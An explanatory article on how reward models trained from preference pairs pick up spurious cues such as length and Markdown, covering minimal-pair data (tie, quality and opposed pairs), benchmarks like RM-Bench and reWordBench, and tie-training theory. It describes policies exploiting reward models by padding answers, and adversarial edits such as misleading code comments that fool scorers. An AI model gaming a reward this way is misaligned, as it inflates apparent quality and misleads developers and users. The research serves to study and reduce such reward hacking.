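# Minimal-pair preference data and spurious features in reward models

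## Reward models, misleading cues and the idea of a minimal pair

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and a second language model, the policy, learns to write responses that score well. This method depends on the score tracking what makes a response good. Reward models also pick up features that tend to accompany good responses without making them good, such as length, bullet points or agreement with the user, and a policy trained on the score will produce more of them.

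One proposed remedy is to train reward models on minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as an editor can manage, in only one attribute. The responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in dozens of ways at once, so a single choice doesn't show which difference mattered to the person who made it.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the response into a single number.

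The people who compare responses never supply such a number. They only say which of two responses they prefer, and the preferred one goes into the data as "chosen", the other as "rejected". To get from choices to scores, developers usually borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the formula becomes

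P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected).

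The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

Only the difference between the scores appears in the loss. Add 100 to both and nothing changes, so a score means something only next to the score of another response to the same prompt. The same goes for the features behind the scores. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, politeness and length. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out the training step for a closely related setting, and for a reward model it comes to

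change in weights ∝ (1 − P) × (features of chosen − features of rejected),

where P is the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. Take two responses that are equally accurate and equally polite, one of 120 words and one of 80, and let the annotator choose the longer. Accuracy and politeness cancel. What remains is 40 words, and the whole update lands on length, whatever the annotator's reason was. A real reward model is a neural network with no tidy list of features, so the cancellation is rougher than this, but its loss too depends on nothing except the gap within the pair.

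### How length becomes a cue

A quality attribute is a property that should decide which response is better, such as factual accuracy or relevance. A spurious feature correlates with the preference labels in the training data but should not decide the score. The standard example is length when the content is the same. Many spurious features are easy to detect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four of them by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text.

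People often choose the longer of two responses, frequently with good reason, since it contains more. In the training data that *RRM* (2024) analyses, around 60% of the chosen responses are the longer ones. A scorer using only length could therefore reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. That gain is small, but measuring length is much easier than checking facts.

Reward models learn the cue more strongly than its imbalance in the training data would suggest. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to open-ended questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (machine-generated dialogues and preferences). They then trained policies on the reward models' scores.

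| Dataset | How often the longer response is the preferred one | Correlation of learned score with length | Share of the policy's reward gain that remains at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

WebGPT is the dataset with the smallest bias towards long responses, yet it produced the reward model whose scores correlated most strongly with length. The training records suggest this happened because the reward models learned much of what they did from a small set of easy examples. On most pairs, the models never became confident in either response. On the rest, they mostly favored the longer one, and the great majority of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was preferred.

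The last column of the table shows why this matters once a policy learns from the score. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, and adding words is easier than improving content. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and almost none of the gain in reward remained when responses of similar length were compared. Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a crude one that only measured how close a response came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting responses to the untrained policy's 56% of the time, against 58% with the learned reward model. These judges may themselves favour longer responses, so the similar results could reflect the evaluation as much as the reward.

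Full reinforcement learning is only one way to use preference data. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change, but a larger N creates more chances for a response to be selected because of a misleading cue.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the same logistic loss to an implicit reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) write this reward as β × log(π / π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and a fixed reference model give to the response, and β is a constant.

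Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by balancing the data, discarding pairs until long responses lost as often as they won. On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The best result was on Stack, where the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Balancing removes the average advantage of long responses, but the two responses in each pair still differ in both length and content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, argue that length and content vary together in natural text, so selecting among natural responses can't separate them. The responses needed to do so have to be written.

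### Quality pairs, tie pairs and opposed pairs

One answer to the question "Why do people put salt on icy roads?" is "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C." Changing "lowers" to "raises" makes the answer wrong but keeps its length the same. Adding filler at the start makes the answer longer but no more informative. These two edits are enough to build three kinds of training pair.

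| Kind of pair | First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality pair | Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | Salt raises the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | First is chosen |
| Tie pair | Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | It is worth noting, in answer to this question, that salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | Equal, or a random winner |
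| Opposed pair | Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | It is worth noting, in answer to this question, that salt raises the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a little below 0 °C. | First is chosen |

In a quality pair, the two responses differ only in a quality attribute, such as accuracy, and the better response is the chosen one. Both responses are equally long, so the effect of length on their rewards cancels and the update changes how the model rewards accuracy. The pair therefore doesn't directly correct a reward model that already favours long responses.

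In a tie pair, the two responses are equally good but differ in spurious features, so only those features can explain a difference in their scores. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give such pairs an explicit tie label, which trains the model to predict a probability of 50% for each response. Moya and colleagues, in their paper on spurious correlation, pick a winner at random and leave the loss function unchanged. Random labels are still useful because a lead for either response raises the average loss. A model that gives the padded answer a lead of 2 points has a loss of 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it does not, or 1.13 on average. With no lead its loss is 0.69, so training shrinks the lead.

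An opposed pair has the spurious feature in the rejected response, so that following the feature gives the wrong answer. A reward model that gives length a lot of weight will score the padded, incorrect response higher, and the correction then lowers the weight on length and raises the weight on accuracy. This correction is stronger than the one a tie gives, but unlike a tie, it can overcorrect. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper by Moya, Semendinger and their co-authors, calls such data "aimed preferences" and warns that they have no natural stopping point, so too many of them can lead the model to penalize the feature. Someone must also identify the feature in advance, while a tie pair works on any spurious feature that differs between its two responses.

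An opposed pair is not strictly minimal, since its responses differ in both accuracy and length, and in practice they differ in much more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) start from an existing chosen response and an existing rejected one, neither of which shows the unwanted feature, and ask a language model to rewrite the rejected one to add the feature. The controlled edit is the change from the rejected response to its rewritten copy. The chosen response is a separate text, and all its original differences from the rejected one remain.

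The names "quality pair", "tie pair" and "opposed pair" are not standard. Published work tends to call all three "counterfactual", a term from the study of causation for what would have happened if one thing had been different and the rest the same. Srivastava and colleagues use it for both quality pairs and tie pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "counterfactual data augmentation" for opposed pairs. Kim and colleagues use the same phrase both for rewrites that change the length but keep the content and for rewrites that change the content but keep the length. In its general sense, counterfactual augmentation means adding edited copies of existing examples with labels that fit the edit, which covers all of these. So if a paper reports that "counterfactual augmentation" reduced length bias, readers can't tell from that alone whether the reward model learned to value accuracy, ignore length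 or penalize it. Success with one kind of pair is also weak evidence that another kind will work.

### Why "spurious" is a judgement

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because a third factor causes both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed machine-learning papers on the subject and found that few used a formal causal definition. Most relied on one or more of four working standards. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that would not hold on new data, that a human doing the task would not use, or that caused harm when used.

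For reward models, these standards can conflict. If an annotator chooses a response because it has tidy bullet points, the correlation is causal and human-like, but a developer may still not want a chatbot that answers everything in bullets. Moya and colleagues say that they call a feature spurious as a design choice, because it should not determine what the policy does, even though it may well influence annotators. Yet they assume in their mathematics that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change. These positions are consistent only if "preferences" means what people would endorse on reflection, which can differ from what they choose when annotating.

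Length is the clearest example of a feature that is sometimes valuable. Singhal and colleagues grant that it may be legitimate to optimise for length, since longer responses can be more informative. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found in controlled experiments that length affects the verdicts of language-model judges through the amount of information in the response. Some users also ask for a long answer, which *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* distinguishes from length bias. Driving the weight on length to zero everywhere can therefore make reward models less accurate, and Bu, Huo and colleagues, in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, blame earlier corrections for doing this.

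Sources differ on the right weight. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tests reward models on school mathematics, argues that length should not affect the reward once correctness is fixed, so that a wordy wrong answer never beats a short right one. It describes this target as "not global length neutrality". Bharadwaj and colleagues instead hold that a reward model should favour a feature about as often as human raters do. In the training data they examined, when only one response had a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and some of that preference surely reflects real convenience. But Kim and colleagues point to studies in which human annotators also prefer longer responses when the content is held constant, so a reward model that matched those annotators perfectly would still reward padding.

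Anyone who builds minimal pairs has to decide for each prompt whether formatting affects the quality of the answer. A numbered list adds nothing to the one-sentence answer about road salt, so the plain and list versions can fairly be labelled a tie. Instructions for changing a tyre are easier to follow when numbered, and labelling that pair a tie would train the reward model to ignore formatting that helps the reader.

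## Tests of reward models on controlled pairs

Minimal pairs can also test whether a model relies on misleading cues. Researchers usually collect test examples in the same way as training examples, so a misleading cue that works in training tends to work in the test too, and a model can score well by using it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a fix for language tasks such as sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. An expert takes a test example and makes small edits that usually change the right answer but keep most of the wording, along with any cues in it. The original and its edited versions make up a contrast set.

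One of the tasks is to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence correctly describes two similar-looking chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, wrote edits like these for ten datasets. They did not choose edits for fooling a model, because that would have tied the test to one model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

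Models at or near the state of the art in 2020 lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points on the edited examples. The largest loss, from 79.9 to 54.2, came on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Gardner and colleagues also measured how often a model got every example in a contrast set right, which on DROP was 39% of the sets. On four of the datasets, researchers who had not written the edits also took the test. They lost 0.4 to 6.8 points while the models lost 4.6 to 15.2, which suggests that the edited examples weren't simply harder.

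A test on controlled pairs has what Gardner and colleagues call "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's rule is wrong somewhere near that example, but a pass is little evidence that the model handles edits the test doesn't include.

Controlled pairs allow two tests of a reward model. An edit that makes a response worse should lower its score, and an edit that changes only the presentation should not change which response the model scores higher.

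### RM-Bench: errors crossed with styles

*RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models in RLHF, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen response higher. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that benchmarks of this kind often take the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model can pass by recognising the stronger model's style.

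One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition with a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks in the box. One reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66, 0.19 higher than the short version.

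RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts for chat, maths, code and safety. For chat, Liu and colleagues took correct answers by GPT-4o, got the model to insert factual errors into them, and had people check both versions. For maths and code, they sampled several GPT-4o solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect. For safety, they paired a refusal with a response that complied. So only the chat pairs come close to being minimal in content.

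Liu and colleagues controlled style more tightly. GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The researchers had it remove the Markdown without changing the content, then summarise the plain version. Pairing each of the three versions of the correct response with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons.

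| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are the averages over the cells with those names, and guessing gives 50% on each. To see how the three numbers hang together, suppose that a correct response leads a wrong one by c points when their styles match, and that the richer style adds s points to whichever response has it. The reward model then gets

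- normal comparisons right when c > 0,
- easy comparisons right when c + s > 0,
- hard comparisons right when c − s > 0.

In the cat example, c is 0.01 and s is 0.19, so the model gets the hard comparison wrong and the others right. Lowering s raises hard accuracy but can lower easy accuracy, since the model got some easy comparisons right because of style. Raising c improves accuracy at every difficulty level.

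Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. These three show the range (accuracy in %):

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average but did worse than guessing on hard comparisons, with only 28.4% accuracy in maths and 30.7% in code. SOLAR had the opposite bias. It did better when the wrong response had the richer style, so s is negative.

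A reward model can become more accurate on hard comparisons solely because it rewards style less. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to make it worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but had not become better at spotting errors. In *DynaCF*, by contrast, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that hard accuracy rose by 8.7 points with easy accuracy almost unchanged.

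RM-Bench scores have risen a lot since 2024. The highest average in *Skill-RM* (2026) is 92.8%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the 2024 leader. The average is the mean of easy, normal and hard accuracy, so hard accuracy must be at least 78.4% even if the model scored 100% on the other two. To achieve this, the developers of the V2 series selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, according to Wang and colleagues. When Singhal and colleagues balanced much smaller datasets for length, accuracy fell. Careful selection on a very large scale evidently works better, at least on the biases that RM-Bench measures.

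Those biases are only length and Markdown, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues measure five features separately. The length comparison also doesn't fully isolate length. In the chat domain, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the wrong answers with Markdown average 489. Each long answer contains an error but also far more information, so a reward model that prefers it may be responding to the information as well as the length. Even the normal comparisons don't quite match on length, because the wrong chat answers in both detailed styles are about 16% longer than the correct ones.

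### reWordBench: changes that should not matter

A reward model should still prefer a good response to a bad one when both contain the same typos. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of robustness by altering the prompt, the responses or both in RewardBench items, in 28 ways that should preserve the ranking. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, maths or safety prompts. Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

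The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an updated version of the first RM-Bench leader, show how much the effect varies.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and responses | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters in place of ordinary letters | 90% | 59% |
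| Correct and wrong maths solutions exchange answer formats | 95% | 73% |
| Comment "# bad" on each line of correct code, "# good" on each line of wrong code | 93% | 22% |

The drop on paraphrases is more troubling than the drops on misleading comments and look-alike characters, because a policy can reword its answers in many ways. Misleading comments are a deliberate attack, and few policies will produce look-alike characters in normal use. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so part of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

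The maths result reveals a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct maths solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong one has it under an "# Answer" heading, so a reward model can score well by favouring boxed answers. The Skywork model lost more than 20 points when the two formats were swapped. InternLM2-20B-Reward lost nothing, which suggests that it relied on something else. Such differences also change the rankings, and the classifier with the highest accuracy on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Srivastava and colleagues have since rerun the test on their own reward models.

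### What reward models memorise

A failure on a controlled pair shows that the reward model relied on a cue in that text, but not why. The cause could be the preference labels, the underlying language model or the training method.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, look for the source in the training data. They use a measure called counterfactual memorisation, which *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied to ordinary language models. "Counterfactual" here refers to leaving a pair out of training, not to editing a response. For each preference pair,

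memorisation = P(recorded choice | pair in the training data) − P(recorded choice | pair not in the training data),

where each P is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, averaged over several training runs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, so that each pair was in 20 of them and missing from 5. Suppose the model gives a choice a probability of 95% after training on it and 40% otherwise. The difference of 0.55 means that the model had to memorise this pair. If the figures are 95% and 93%, the model could predict the choice from what it had learned on other pairs, whether that was a sound rule or a crude one.

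The pairs come from two collections of real conversations, PRISM and Community. In PRISM, people compared responses from 21 language models, while in Community all the responses to a given message come from the same model. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every response with 84 features, including its complexity, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small network to predict the reward models' performance on a pair from the differences in these features and from the datasets' records, such as which model wrote each response.

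The effect of length was consistent with the controlled tests. The reward models tended to predict people's choices of longer or more complex responses without having seen the pair in training, but had to memorise choices of simpler ones. In PRISM, many of the most memorised pairs had a brief chosen response, sometimes a single word.

Compliance followed the same pattern. Reward models easily predicted a preference for a response that did what the user asked, but in PRISM they had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. Community had too few such cases to show whether the same was true there. Unlike length, agreement with the user did not act as a general shortcut in these datasets. Features related to it had little effect overall, and the models did worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen response uncritically adopted the user's framing.

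Apart from how strongly the user preferred the chosen response, the strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which language model had written each response. The reward models were not given the models' names but could learn their styles. They favoured responses from generally popular models and did badly on unseen pairs in which such a model had lost. This shortcut may be mistaken for good judgement when the test responses come from the same models. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on users or response models that are not in the training data.

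This evidence is less direct than that from edited pairs because the conversations are natural and their features vary together. For example, refusals are often short, and some models write longer responses than others. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causes. They also had only five runs without each pair, and their main reward models had only about 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

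### Whether better scores lead to better policies

A fixed test also cannot show how a policy will exploit a reward model, because the test's responses predate training and the policy keeps generating new ones. Researchers can only check whether reward models with better test scores tend to produce better policies.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' RewardBench scores and the results of RLHF. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, compared four reward models trained on different preference datasets with the policies trained on their scores. The reward models' RM-Bench performance had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance on maths, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Policies also depended less on style when their reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat. This is weak evidence,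 because the comparison covered only four reward models and the correlation of 0.55 was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original benchmark with a harder one. Most items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. The highest score in the paper is 84.1%, and the highest in *Skill-RM* is 85.0%. One of the benchmark's six parts, called Ties, resembles a set of tie pairs, though most of the benchmark's responses are not controlled edits. The questions in Ties have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.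 The model that scored 84.1% overall got 81.2% on Ties, while the model that ranked third overall got 90.6%.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling but predict reinforcement learning results less reliably. If the reward model and the policy came from different model families, the policy could turn out much worse, even when the reward model had scored well.

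## Theory of what each kind of pair does to the learned reward

A failed test on a controlled pair shows that a weight is misplaced, but not how training put it there or which kind of minimal pair would remove it. Moya and colleagues answered much of this at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. Their proofs cover ordinary preference data and tie pairs, but the same equations apply to quality pairs and opposed pairs. Related theory exists for linear models of edited classification data and for Crome, the training method of Srivastava and colleagues.

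### Where the weights settle

In the model, the score of a response is a weighted sum of its features. Moya and colleagues divide these into causal features (the quality attributes) and spurious ones, so Δφ, the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, also has a causal part and a spurious part. They work with DPO and a "log-linear" policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The loss on a pair is then

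loss = −log σ(β θ·Δφ),

where θ is the change in the weights from the reference model, and θ·Δφ multiplies each feature difference by its weight and adds up the results. With β = 1 and reference weights of zero, this is the ordinary reward-model loss, so the results hold for reward models too.

Two summaries of the data determine the outcome. The mean of Δφ, written μ, is how far chosen responses lead rejected ones on each feature, on average. The matrix Σ contains the average products of these differences. Its entries Σ_cc and Σ_ss, the second moments, are the average squared differences in the causal and spurious features. The cross-moment Σ_cs is the average product of the causal and spurious differences, and it is positive if the response with more of one feature tends to have more of the other.

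Each pair pushes the weights by β(1 − P)Δφ, where P is again the model's probability for the recorded choice. At the start, P is ½ for every pair, so the average push is (β/2)μ. If chosen responses are longer on average, length gains weight from the first step.

As the weights grow, the model becomes more confident and the push weakens. For small score gaps, 1 − P is roughly ½ − (β/4)θ·Δφ. The error is below 0.02 while the gap is under 1, and reaches about 0.12 at a gap of 2. Putting this into the average gives

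average push = (β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ,

and training settles where the push is zero:

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

With one causal and one spurious feature, this is a pair of equations:

Σ_cc θ_c + Σ_cs θ_s = (2/β)μ_c

Σ_cs θ_c + Σ_ss θ_s = (2/β)μ_s

Solving them for the spurious weight gives

θ_s = (2/β) × (μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c / Σ_cc) / (Σ_ss − Σ_cs² / Σ_cc).

### Mean bias and correlation leakage

The term μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c / Σ_cc is the average lead of chosen responses on the spurious feature minus the lead expected from the feature's correlation with quality alone. When this difference is not zero, the learned reward puts weight on the spurious feature.

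Moya and colleagues distinguish two routes to a mismatch. In "mean spurious bias", chosen responses have on average more of a spurious feature, such as length, so the model gives the feature weight even if it is unrelated to quality. In "correlation leakage", the spurious feature varies with the causal one, which can produce weight even if chosen and rejected responses have equal amounts of the feature on average. This weight can be negative, although the name suggests that length would be rewarded for its correlation with quality. If better responses tend to be longer, yet chosen responses are no longer than rejected ones, something must have counted against length, and the model learns a penalty for it.

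Their theorem is that either route "generically" leads to a nonzero spurious weight, meaning in all cases except those where the terms cancel exactly. The important exception is when people choose by a Bradley–Terry rule that depends only on the causal feature, and the model measures this feature perfectly. The lead on the spurious feature is then, within the same approximation, just what its correlation with quality predicts, and its weight is zero. So correlation alone doesn't make a reward model use length. Annotators must also respond to length itself, or the model must measure quality badly enough for length to add information, and both are realistic.

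More data of the same kind does not help, because μ and Σ describe the source of the data and a larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall at deployment into an estimation term, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which does not depend on that number. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on features that included a shortcut, which tracked quality with much less noise than the causal features did. When they reversed the shortcut's correlation with quality, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

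A spurious weight does no harm as long as the feature keeps its relation to quality. If the feature's average lead changes, the expected log-likelihood of the right choices changes by about (β/2)θ_s times the change in the lead. Optimising a policy against the score is likely to cause such a change. Once the WebGPT policies of Singhal and colleagues had learned to write longer answers, length no longer had the same relation to quality as in the preference data.

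### One example, three kinds of pair

This example uses invented numbers, and its results come from solving the linearised equations, not from Moya and colleagues. Let β be 1, accuracy the causal feature and length the spurious one. In ordinary pairs, chosen responses lead by 0.3 on accuracy and 0.2 on length. Both second moments are 1 and the cross-moment is 0.5. The correlation with accuracy accounts for 0.15 of the length lead, and the remaining 0.05 gives length a weight of 0.133. Accuracy gets a weight of 0.533, but would get 0.6 if the model could not use length.

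Now replace half of the ordinary pairs with minimal pairs of one kind:

- tie pairs, with a second moment of 1 for length and no difference in accuracy;
- quality pairs, with a mean of 0.3 and a second moment of 1 for accuracy and no difference in length;
- opposed pairs, with means of 0.3 for accuracy and −0.6 for length, second moments of 1 and a cross-moment of −0.5.

| Training data | Mean (accuracy, length) | Second moments (accuracy, length) | Cross-moment | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
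|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| Half tie pairs | 0.15, 0.1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.057 |
| Half quality pairs | 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.114 |
| Half opposed pairs | 0.3, −0.2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.600 | −0.400 |

Tie pairs cut the weight on length by more than half. Because their labels are random, they have a mean of zero and favour neither length nor its absence. They add only to the second moment of length, which increases the penalty on any weight given to it. The share of ties therefore does not need to be exact. The weight on length falls from 0.116 with 10% ties to 0.010 with 90%, but it never crosses zero.

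Quality pairs barely change the weight on length, and they do so only indirectly. They contain no difference in length, so they add nothing to either side of the second equation. With these numbers, that equation is always

θ_s = 0.4 − 0.5 θ_c,

however many quality pairs there are, as long as some ordinary pairs remain. The weight on length falls only if the weight on accuracy rises. Here it does, because quality pairs alone would settle at an accuracy weight of 0.6, above the 0.533 from ordinary data. But suppose the quality pairs had a mean of only 0.2, perhaps because some labels were wrong. Alone they would settle at 0.4. In the half-and-half mixture they would pull the accuracy weight down to 0.457, and the weight on length would *rise* to 0.171.

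If all the data are quality pairs, the second equation becomes 0 = 0. The weight on length then stays where it was before training, so training neither introduces a length bias nor removes an existing one. With even a small share of ordinary pairs, the equation constrains the weight again, and the weight moves towards 0.1, though slowly if ordinary pairs are rare.

Opposed pairs work by changing the mean, which makes them powerful and easy to overdo. When they make up half of the data, they turn a mild preference for length into a penalty three times as large. A 10% share would bring the weight to zero, and a 20% share would bring it to −0.11. To reach zero, a developer would need to know the original bias quite accurately.

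This comparison is a little unfair to quality pairs because the linear model fixes the features in advance and lets training change only their weights. A real reward model can also get better at detecting wrong facts, and quality pairs are a natural way to teach it. On RM-Bench, tie pairs should mainly lower the bonus for style, while quality pairs could widen the reward gap between correct and wrong answers.

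### The tie-training theorem

Moya and colleagues use the name "tie training" for adding randomly labelled tie pairs to ordinary data. If α is the share of ordinary pairs, the weights settle where

(αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie)θ = (2α/β)μ.

The matrix Σ_tie is zero except in its spurious part, so ties act as a penalty on spurious weights and leave the causal ones alone, at least directly. To put a number on the effect, Moya and colleagues assume that every spurious feature difference has the same second moment, v in ordinary pairs and t in ties, and that these differences don't vary together. Then

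spurious weight with ties / spurious weight without ties ≤ αv / (αv + (1 − α)t).

With half ties and v = t, the limit is 0.5. The reduction in the example, from 0.133 to 0.057, is a ratio of 0.43, which is within that limit. Large contrasts reduce the spurious weight more than large numbers of ties do. If only 30% of the pairs are ties but t is five times v, at most 32% of the spurious weight remains.

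Adding ties changes how causal and spurious features interact in the equations, and the theorem relies on Moya and colleagues' assumption that this does not strengthen the overall drive towards spurious weight. With a single spurious feature, the linearised equations guarantee the reduction in spurious weight without this assumption. With several spurious features, ties that vary only one of them can move weight to another.

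In another invented example, length and bold text are unrelated to quality but tend to occur together. Each has a second moment of 1, their cross-moment is 0.5, and chosen responses lead by 0.125 on length and 0.1 on bold text. Ordinary training gives length a weight of 0.2 and bold text a weight of 0.1. If half the data is replaced with ties that vary only length, again with a second moment of 1, the weight on length falls to 0.086 but the weight on bold text rises to 0.157. The remedy is to vary many features across the ties.

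Ties can also improve the causal weights. In the example, the weight on accuracy rose from 0.533 to 0.571, closer to the 0.6 it would have if length were not a feature. Moya and colleagues call this "causal decontamination". In a simulation with five causal and five spurious features, they measured how far the causal weights were from the values they would take without spurious features. Adding ties reduced this distance to roughly a fifth of its original value.

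The two responses in a tie don't need to be exactly equal in quality. If they differ slightly, the random label also mildly penalizes the causal weights. In a simulation where the ties had a causal variance of 0.1 and a spurious variance of 5, the spurious weights still shrank nearly as predicted. The labels must still be balanced, because always naming the same kind of response as the winner would bring back a mean bias.

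All these formulas assume small score gaps. In some of the linear simulations, the gaps grew well past 1 during training, and the spurious weights ended up larger than predicted. The formulas are a good guide to the direction of the effect in a fully trained reward model, but not its size.

### Tests of tie training

Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network whose input did not label features as causal or spurious. They generated both kinds of features, scrambled them with a fixed random network and trained a second network to score the result. They made ties by flipping the sign of the spurious features and keeping the causal ones the same. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 0.25 to 0.7, and accuracy on data like the training set did not fall. The benefit appeared only with large training sets, because with few pairs the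 main problem was ordinary estimation error.

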